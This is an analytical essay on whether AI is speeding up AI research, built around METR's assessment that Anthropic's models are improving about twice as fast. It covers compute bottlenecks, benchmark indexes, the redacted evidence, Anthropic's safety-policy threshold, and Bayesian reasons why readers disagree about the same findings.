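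It may not be possible to separate the two sources cleanly. One study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that methods improved by about 2.5x a year for the largest models but only 1.5x a year for small ones. Some better methods evidently help only in large training runs. If researchers found such methods faster while training runs grew at the old rate, part of the benefit would be delayed until more chips were available.

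### Does scarce compute cap the gain?

Under Greenblatt's formula, enough researcher uplift could make research any number of times faster on the same chips. Many economists would instead expect labor and compute to be complements, meaning that each is of little use without enough of the other. In that case, a fixed supply of compute would limit the research speedup, however fast people worked.

The ceiling depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between research labor and compute. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson lists ceilings for different values of a related number, ρ, which equals (σ − 1)/σ. If labor and compute have equal weight and compute stays fixed, then

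research speedup = (0.5 + 0.5 × uplift^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the second term shrinks toward zero as uplift grows, leaving a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). The table shows some of Davidson's ceilings, the ceiling for ρ = −0.4 (the value used by the research group Epoch AI), and the formula's results for smaller gains. The last column uses Greenblatt's assumption that two thirds of progress comes from research.

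| ρ | σ | Highest possible research speedup | Research speedup at 4x uplift | Uplift that doubles the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2x | 1.60x | impossible |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4x | 1.78x | 14x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7x | 1.82x | 11x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32x | 1.91x | 7.7x |
| 0 | 1 | none | 2.00x | 6.3x |

A 4x uplift gives a research speedup of between 1.6x and 2x in every row, even though the ceilings range from 2x to infinity. The dispute over a cap therefore matters less for how much AI speeds up research today than for the future, when AI might do the work of far more researchers than any company employs.

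A cap could also explain Anthropic's 40x. If σ were about 0.6, research could never go more than 2.8x faster, and doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of around 40x. A σ of 0.6 is within the range that economists have estimated, which Davidson expresses as a ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. But these estimates come from the wider economy, and AI research may be different. Greenblatt thinks AI research is closer to the Cobb-Douglas case in the last row, which has no cap.

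Researchers can save compute by choosing experiments more carefully, testing ideas on small models first, or moving to research that needs fewer experiments. One of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) expects companies with abundant AI labor to shift toward such research. The model leaves out this shift and assumes that automating more of the coding helps less and less as experiments run short of compute. Including experiment compute delayed its forecast of a superhuman coder by about a year.

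People who expect a tight cap on the speedup reply that ideas that work in small models can fail in large ones, so companies eventually have to run big, expensive tests. Some methods help only at large scale, which supports this argument.

### What AI companies' spending shows

The most direct attempt to measure σ is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which looks at what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If compute can easily replace people, the companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee.

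By this measure, they did. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, which would make labor and compute good substitutes and remove the ceiling.

But progress may depend on how many experiments researchers can run at close to the size of the largest models, rather than on their total compute. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as compute became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't use people instead. When Whitfill and Wu allow for this, their estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

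With equal weights, a 4x increase in labor would make research 2.3x faster and AI progress 1.87x faster if σ is 2.58, the higher of the two estimates. If σ is zero, neither would speed up.

One reason to prefer the lower estimate is that accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were what mattered. But the lower estimate also depends more on the study's weakest data. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, though that number is one of the two inputs they were studying. They had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and warn that neither estimate is reliable.

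Both later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call these findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model from October, also accepts that compute for experiments could limit progress, but leaves the full role of compute to future research.

A company could answer more of this question by randomly varying the labor and compute its teams get, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive. They suggest a cheaper survey, in which managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A manager who agreed with Greenblatt would estimate that twice the compute makes research about 1.37x faster (2^0.45). An estimate close to 2x for compute alone would suggest that compute is the main limit and that faster researchers add little.

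### How long does the gain last?

All these conversions give the immediate change in pace. The gain fades if later improvements are harder to find. The AI Futures Project found that its earlier model left this out, which implied that a permanent 2x speedup in research effort would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever.

The gain could fade quickly on Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, which assume that research effort and the efficiency of methods have both tripled each year. On those numbers, a single doubling of research effort would eventually make methods twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been. That would put the company about seven and a half months ahead (ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years), after which progress would return to its old pace.

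For AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each better model has to increase effective research effort enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires at least 15% more research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's public models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI added nothing to research effort at the start of that period and multiplied it by 4 at the end, the increase would be only 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues consider 4x "very likely" an overestimate, and Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55x would give less than 3% per point.

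The 9% is also calculated as if all of the researcher uplift were extra research effort, though experiments need compute as well. Greenblatt's formula reduces the 4x to 2.14x, or about 5% per point. But the effect of the newest models may be much larger than the average over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out that it will soon pass 15%.

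## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

Estimating the pace of AI progress from researchers' speed requires several guesses. With access to a company's records, one can instead measure how fast its models improve, as METR did at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI caused most of the increase. The public evidence for the second claim is much weaker than for the first.

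METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic from mid-August to the end of October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with employees and examined training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR didn't ask to try these models itself. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that METR got more access than it had expected.

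Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3x or 3x. The estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and a result that someone can grade.

### The index behind the estimate

The public part of METR's case uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An ordinary average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because different models take different tests and new models find the old tests too easy. The index instead estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

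probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. Because every model is on the same scale, METR could compare how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

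| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x (interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, before the newest internal models | about 1.7x |

A 1.9x speedup would mean that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The interval of 1.5x to 2.8x is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that it leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

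The assumption matters so much because index points have no natural unit. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's graph on LessWrong, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which at 1.9x implies about 15 points a year before. If the tasks at the hard end of the scale were closer together in difficulty than the scale implies, so that each recent point represented a quarter less progress, the 29 points would shrink to about 22 and the acceleration would fall to 1.4x with the same test results. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already solve nearly all of the tasks, so the newest scores depend on a small number of hard ones.

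METR offers two interpretations of the 1.4x figure it got when it included other developers' models. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make the comparison unfair to Anthropic.

Progress may have jumped once rather than sped up. If Claude Mythos Preview was an unusually large step and later models improved at the old rate, a line drawn through all of them would still be steeper than before. Mowshowitz considers this a valid reading of the public models alone, but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out. METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, and including these newer models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

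dprkay combines the two explanations and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. The new slope is 1.69 times the old one if it begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for researchers to benefit from the model. dprkay chose both lines after seeing the data, and the error bars on the scores are large, so these lines are not a better estimate than METR's. But they show that a sustained acceleration well below 2x can also fit the data.

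### What else could have caused it?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

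METR's interviews suggest how AI could speed up AI progress. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right, most of AI's effect comes from helping people rather than replacing them.

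The most obvious rival explanation is computing power. In the spring of 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Anthropic might have trained Mythos on an unusually large amount of compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so it may have been about five times as large. A company can't keep making increases of that size, so the gain would be temporary. METR, which saw the internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But a faster-growing supply of chips for experiments would also speed up research, and METR's finding doesn't by itself rule that out.

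Anthropic has also been hiring. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and by dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it. But Anthropic was already hiring before October 2025, so the earlier pace already includes the benefit. Hiring would explain a faster pace only if Anthropic had added researchers faster than before, or better ones, and the public evidence doesn't show whether it did.

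METR notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which could make its later progress look more dramatic. Todd had also suggested that Anthropic might have been behind on the index and catching up. This would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes other developers, whose models improved faster during Anthropic's slow stretch.

The most specific alternative explanation concerns training methods. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments on LessWrong, responds to METR's assessment by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. In 2024, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast around when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but their rate of improvement rose by a similar amount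 in late 2025. That increase is visible in the public index without internal data.

Nostalgebraist argues that if AI agents had added a second acceleration to the one from reasoning models, the best models overall should now be improving at about four times the original pace. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, at different times. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling in 2024, because agents were not good enough then. Anthropic may simply have made the same change to its training later.

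METR could accept much of this, since it also thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is harder to explain why the pace has stayed high since then. Ryan Greenblatt estimated a researcher uplift of 1.55x for April 2026, which would have made progress only about 1.18 times as fast. Todd did nearly the same calculation that spring and concluded that AI probably hadn't made researchers productive enough to explain Mythos. Yet METR's main analysis fits one steeper line to the whole year.

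For AI to account for 80% of the acceleration by October, either the original boost must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew, or the pace must have risen further during the year. dprkay favors a rising pace, of perhaps 1.5x for much of 2026 and about 2x only recently. A year of noisy scores isn't enough to tell which happened. METR had other evidence about AI's role, but Anthropic redacted it.

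### What Anthropic redacted

METR published a table of the evidence it had seen but could not describe. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to explain without revealing what they covered.

Outsiders can examine the index and see why it supports anything from 1.1x to 2.9x, but the redactions hide some of what led METR to settle on about 2x. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the redactions also remove all the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. In one quotation that dprkay picks out, an Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]", so readers can't tell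 which cause other than AI the researcher favored.

Forecasts have the same problem. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is less useful because Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot examine the reasoning.

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it disclosed several facts that bear on its independence. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. These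 facts don't show that the conclusions are wrong, but a reader who accepts the 80% is mostly trusting METR's judgment. METR itself says the redactions leave the public relying on that judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### Evidence from other measurements

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated, without using any internal data. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, to each of four measures of AI ability. It then tested how well each curve predicted the scores of later models when fitted only to earlier ones. Curves with an acceleration did better on three of the four measures. The best fit across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

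Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Models get five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

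Epoch AI's analysis supports the claim that AI progress has sped up, but it weakens the case that AI is the cause. The acceleration it found began in 2024, before agents could do much research work, so a new training method is apparently enough to double the pace. A second doubling at one company could have the same kind of cause.

METR measures progress in time horizons, which are easier to interpret than index points. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

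Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. An earlier post, *METR Time Horizons*, compares METR's original estimate of seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year, with a newer trend of 3.5 months. That is a real acceleration, but the doubling time in November 2026 was no shorter than 3.5 months. Steady doubling of time horizons corresponds to a straight line on the capability index, so this measure shows no clear sign of a further speedup in 2026. That fits nostalgebraist's view of the industry better than a new, AI-driven acceleration. But the time horizons are for public models from several companies, and METR has changed the tasks, so the pace inside Anthropic could still be faster.

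The estimate has other weaknesses. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks at the time, Understanding AI warned that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact, because METR had too few tasks hard enough to find the model's limit. METR has since added longer tasks, which reduces the problem for now. *METR Time Horizons* adds that companies put disproportionate effort into coding, so a measure based on coding tasks may overstate general progress. The faster trend could also be temporary. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already takes such a large share of training compute that companies may not be able to double it again.

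METR's November update also included tasks that are harder to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers need this kind of judgment to choose what to work on, so an AI that improves twice as fast at gradable tasks may not be improving twice as fast at research.

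On November 22, OpenAI published a record of pretraining loss on its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any training in reasoning or following instructions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

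Reasoning training can't directly explain this drop in loss, because it comes after pretraining. The result also suggests that Anthropic is not the only company to have sped up. But loss falling seven times faster doesn't mean that ability is improving seven times faster, and the figure can't be compared directly with METR's 1.9x. An unusually large training run or a better selection of training data could also lower the loss quickly. If AI wrote much of the test code, newer models might also predict it better because they were trained on more AI-written text. Even if better methods explain the whole drop, the record doesn't show whether AI helped find them.

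### What would this imply about researchers?

Applying Greenblatt's formula in reverse to METR's two estimates gives the researcher uplift they would imply. This calculation is only a rough illustration, and neither METR nor Greenblatt published it.

- A pace of 1.9x is 0.9 above the old one. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72x.
- If a third of progress comes from larger training runs that AI doesn't affect, research itself must have gone (1.72 − 1/3) / (2/3), or 2.08 times as fast.
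- With an exponent of 0.55 on labor, that takes an uplift of 2.08^(1/0.55), or about 3.8x.

The table repeats the calculation for the other paces that METR reported or would not have found surprising.

| Pace of progress | Uplift if AI caused 50% of the increase | If 80% | If 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.7x | 2.0x |
| 1.4x | 1.6x | 2.0x | 2.4x |
| 1.9x | 2.6x | 3.8x | 4.7x |
| 3x | 5.3x | 9.3x | 12.4x |

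An uplift of 3.8x is well above both Greenblatt's 1.55x for April and Thomas Kwa's 2.5x for the second quarter. Models improved between those dates and October, so all three could be right if uplift rose quickly. Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If the true pace was at the bottom of METR's range, the implied uplift is 1.7x, close to Greenblatt's 1.55x.

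Cotra works backward from the same assessment and gets a much larger number. She supposes that AI alone doubles the pace, which would require methods to improve two to three times as fast. If labor and experiment compute have equal weight, that figure must be squared, giving an uplift of 4x to 9x. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, so that after months of rapid progress, maintaining the pace takes more uplift. She therefore suggests about 10x but calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's October staff polls gave a similar figure, 12x, but they were too informal to add much support.

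The 3.8x figure depends heavily on the exponent. Within Greenblatt's plausible range, an exponent of 0.3 gives 11x and 0.7 gives 2.8x. The formula also equates a rise in index points with a rise in the overall pace of AI progress, though the index covers only gradable tasks. The old pace already included some help from AI, so the uplift compared with having no AI would be somewhat higher.

### One company, several verdicts

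Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to judge whether its rate of progress has doubled. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the company meets the policy's threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The increase must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to more compute or other inputs.

In February, Anthropic concluded that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) objected in its review that Anthropic had overlooked a large acceleration that could come before AI fully automated research. In its next report, published in August, Anthropic estimated the acceleration. It still rated the risk as low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, described the company as less confident because its best tests had become too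 easy for its models.

The public version of the August report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated from the numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have informed readers better than "less than 2".

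METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. The two disagreed more about how to describe an estimate almost exactly at the threshold than about the data. Because the uncertainty ranged from 1.5x to 2.8x, a company could honestly report a result above or below the threshold.

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. The November 10 amendment then declared the threshold met, based on expected rather than observed progress. The policy allows this because either an observed or an expected doubling is enough.

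The wording of the threshold allows a further disagreement. METR's 1.9x nearly meets it if the total pace counts, but if AI's contribution alone has to double the pace, METR's figures put that contribution at only about 1.7x. The comparison with the company's fastest earlier rate could lower the figure further, if the slow stretch before late 2025 makes METR's baseline too low. Anthropic relied on its expectations, so it didn't have to settle these points. Outsiders can't check those expectations either, because Anthropic redacted the details of its forecasts from METR's assessment.

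## Why the same evidence leaves people disagreeing

Anthropic redacted most of METR's evidence that AI caused the acceleration, so readers have to decide how much to trust METR's judgment. Their existing beliefs affect that decision, as they affect how readers interpret every other study of the subject. Two careful people can therefore read the same reports and disagree more than they did before.

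Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows how this happens:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3:1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

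### A worked example

Suppose two readers, Ruth and Owen, are judging whether AI had at least doubled the speed of AI research by late 2026. Ruth starts out thinking it probably had, and Owen thinking it probably hadn't. They both read a poll in which an AI company's staff report large gains, and then METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed programmers down.

Ruth thinks the poll result is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She thinks the trial barely matters, because it tested old tools on different work. Owen thinks staff would report large gains whether or not the claim is true, and he gives the trial much more weight than Ruth does.

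| Evidence | Ruth's ratio | Ruth's odds | Ruth's probability | Owen's ratio | Owen's odds | Owen's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | | 3 | 75% | | 0.33 | 25% |
| Staff poll | 2 | 6 | 86% | 1.1 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 2025 trial | 0.9 | 5.4 | 84% | 0.5 | 0.18 | 15% |
| A new measurement | 4 | 21.6 | 96% | 4 | 0.73 | 42% |

After the poll and the trial, the gap between the two sides has grown from 50 percentage points to 69. Both agree that the poll supports the claim and the trial counts against it, and they disagree only about which matters more.

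They then read a new measurement that they trust equally. It raises both their estimates, but Owen still thinks the claim is probably false. Ruth's odds, which were 9 times Owen's at the start and 29 times after the trial, are still 29 times his, because the measurement multiplied both by 4. Two more measurements like it would bring Owen to 92%, but only if all three were independent, which three analyses of the same benchmark scores would not be.

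### Where the ratios come from

Ruth and Owen could give the poll different ratios even if they disagreed about only one thing, whether people's reports of their own speedup track reality. Suppose they both accept these probabilities of a poll result as high as the one they read:

| | If research is at least twice as fast | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reports track reality | 50% | 10% |
| Reports don't track reality | 50% | 50% |

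If r is the probability that reports track reality, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / (0.1r + 0.5(1 − r)). Ruth's ratio of 2 means she puts r at about 63%, and Owen's ratio of 1.1 means he puts it at about 11%.

Owen's and Ruth's ratios for the trial depend on whether they think old results still apply to new tools. Owen may think that the causes of the slowdown, such as unwritten knowledge about a project, would hold back any model. Ruth can point out that the programmers who returned for METR's second trial took less time with AI, and Owen can reply that METR itself distrusts that trial's data.

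Owen's likelihood ratio of 0.5 is hard to defend for this claim. It implies that a slowdown among 16 open-source programmers in early 2025 was half as likely if AI research was going to be twice as fast by late 2026. Those programmers were not doing AI research, and the tools have changed a lot since then.

Readers also differ on whether to trust data from companies that sell AI tools. If a company publishes only flattering figures, a flattering figure is about as likely to appear whether the claim it supports is true or false, so it is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A company's admissions deserve more weight because it has less reason to invent them. A reader can therefore reasonably doubt that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code measures productivity, but believe the company's statement that the figure overstates the gain.

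More independent data doesn't always settle the disagreement, because people on both sides can accurately cite the same data. *Vibe Coding* describes records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

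### Why the pieces can't be weighed separately

Multiplying the ratios, as in the table, assumes that neither study affects how to interpret the other. But the programmers in METR's trial also misjudged their own speed, so the trial is also evidence about how reliable polls are.

Suppose the trial lowers Ruth's confidence that reports track reality from 63% to 30%. The poll's ratio is then only 1.3, and her final probability is 78% instead of 84%. Owen may have made the opposite mistake. If he already distrusted the poll because of the trial, and his ratio of 0.5 for the trial also reflects what it showed about self-reports, he has counted that evidence twice. If the trial's direct evidence about speed justifies a ratio of 0.8, his final probability should be 23% instead of 15%.

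These corrections reduce the gap from 69 points to 55 without any new evidence. The remaining gap exists because Ruth and Owen started with different views and still disagree about how reliable polls are.

### How METR reconciled its own results

In 2025, METR had to reconcile the trial with its own benchmark results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about half of the benchmark tasks that take a person an hour. Many of the trial's tasks were about that long, and the programmers mostly used that model and one other, yet AI slowed them down.

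METR suggests several ways to reconcile these results. The benchmarks may overstate what AI can do, because their tasks are self-contained and graded automatically. The trial may understate it, because programmers could have got more out of the same models with better prompts or more computing power. Or both may be accurate for different kinds of work, since the programmers in the trial knew their projects very well and those projects had unusually high standards. The perception gap that Becker and colleagues found could explain anecdotes of large speedups.

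METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested whether benchmarks overstate AI's ability. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two of the trial's projects, without human help. Its code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time, which is similar to the benchmark result. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had poor documentation.

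So the benchmark and the trial differed partly in their standard for finished work. But METR also estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix the agent's work, compared with the roughly 78 minutes the original programmers had taken to do each task. Taken at face value, these figures imply that starting from the agent's attempt would make the work nearly twice as fast. Someone who believes in large speedups could cite that estimate, while a sceptic could cite the 15 failures.

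METR's estimate of 42 minutes is probably too low. Its reviewers could compare each attempt with a finished human solution, which someone doing the task for the first time wouldn't have. The estimate also seems to leave out time spent writing prompts and waiting. METR calls it very rough and notes that a better agent might have done better.

METR left open whether models would improve at documentation and code quality as fast as at passing tests. If companies train models mainly on what a computer can grade, documentation and code quality could lag behind. If they do, Owen has more reason to think the old trial still applies.

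### When is it rational to move apart?

In 1979, the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies. One found that the death penalty deterred crime, and the other found that it didn't. Afterwards, the supporters believed more strongly that it deterred crime, and the opponents believed more strongly that it didn't. The psychologists blamed a bias in how people process evidence.

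Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that perfect reasoners' beliefs can also diverge when they see the same evidence. In their example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

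This can happen only if the evidence depends on something besides the claim itself, such as who is playing white. If two people agree exactly on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, it must move them in the same direction, whatever they believed at first. For the death penalty study, Jern and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected researchers' findings to match the researchers' own beliefs, and may have thought most researchers disagreed with them. Participants would then find a study that supported their view surprising and persuasive, while an opposing study would be what they expected from a biased researcher.

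People's opinions of METR can also affect which of its findings they believe. Someone who thinks METR's staff overrate AI will be convinced by its finding that AI slowed developers down, because the staff hadn't expected it, and will discount the staff's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled. This is reasonable if there is good reason to think the staff overrate AI.

In April 2026, Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt drew opposite conclusions from the possibility that Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend because AI had sped up the research behind it. Anthropic argued that earlier models would have caused that speedup, so it wouldn't count against Mythos. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt calls this backward. He argues that if weaker models had sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

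Sharing more evidence doesn't necessarily bring people closer to agreement. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* concludes that even two ideally rational people can keep moving further apart in their beliefs while seeing the same endless stream of evidence.

### How to recognize bias

The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, distinguishes two ways of resisting unwelcome evidence. A dogmatist reasons that a belief is true, so any evidence against it must be misleading. Other people look harder at the evidence and find a real flaw, which is as good a reason for doubt as it would be if someone on the other side had found it.

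Kelly objects to dogmatism because it makes conclusions depend on the order in which people encounter the evidence. Someone who read METR's trial in 2025 might become a sceptic and dismiss the later polls, while someone who read the polls first might dismiss the trial. They would hold opposite beliefs on the same evidence only because they read it in a different order. Lord, Ross and Lepper thought people could reasonably trust a study more if it fit a well-supported belief. Kelly rejects this milder view too, for the same reason.

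People usually search harder for other explanations of a result when it is unwelcome or unexpected. They tend to find some, and each one makes the result weaker evidence. Becker and colleagues looked for so many explanations of the slowdown because it surprised them, and they might well have looked for fewer if AI had saved time. Kelly compares this habit to the way scientists concentrate on anomalies, and doesn't think it unreasonable. But he concludes that people who know about it should be less confident in beliefs it has probably strengthened.

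Evidence on both sides of this dispute should meet the same standard. METR's 2025 trial and the staff survey that Anthropic used for Opus 4.6 each had 16 participants, so anyone who dismisses one because it was small should explain why the other deserves more weight. Likewise, a sceptic who rejects programmers' reports of speedups shouldn't rely on other programmers' reports of slowdowns, unless someone timed the work.

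Dorst thinks polarization has largely rational causes, but *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* notes that beliefs often change in predictable ways, which standard Bayesian reasoning doesn't allow. The paper describes another check: a reasoner's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If Ruth is at 75% and sees a 60% chance that the next report will raise her to 85%, she must also see a 40% chance that it will lower her to 60% (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 60 = 75). If she can't imagine a report that would lower her that far, she is either underconfident now or likely to misread the next report.

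### People who moved, or said what would move them

Greenblatt said in advance that if the 4x from Anthropic's poll were the true uplift, his median forecast for the full automation of coding would fall from 4 years to about 1.3. His forecast for AI that matches people at AI research as a whole would fall from 5 years to about 2.5. He guesses that some Anthropic staff would lengthen their forecasts if they learned the true figure was lower than they thought, and that people more sceptical than he is would also respond to a credible measurement.

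Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

Some of Patel's evidence is about AI companies. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled. The top 10% of OpenAI's researchers by use of coding agents went from about $1,000 of use a day to over $7,000 in one summer. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The OpenAI figure measures use, not output, and Anthropic's 26% depends on what counts as leading.

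Patel also gives mathematics a lot of weight, because AI went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question, in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that solving well-defined problems matters more in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly want methods that work, while mathematicians mainly want understanding. This argument is about what AI will soon be able to do, so someone could accept it and still think that AI had sped up research only modestly so far.

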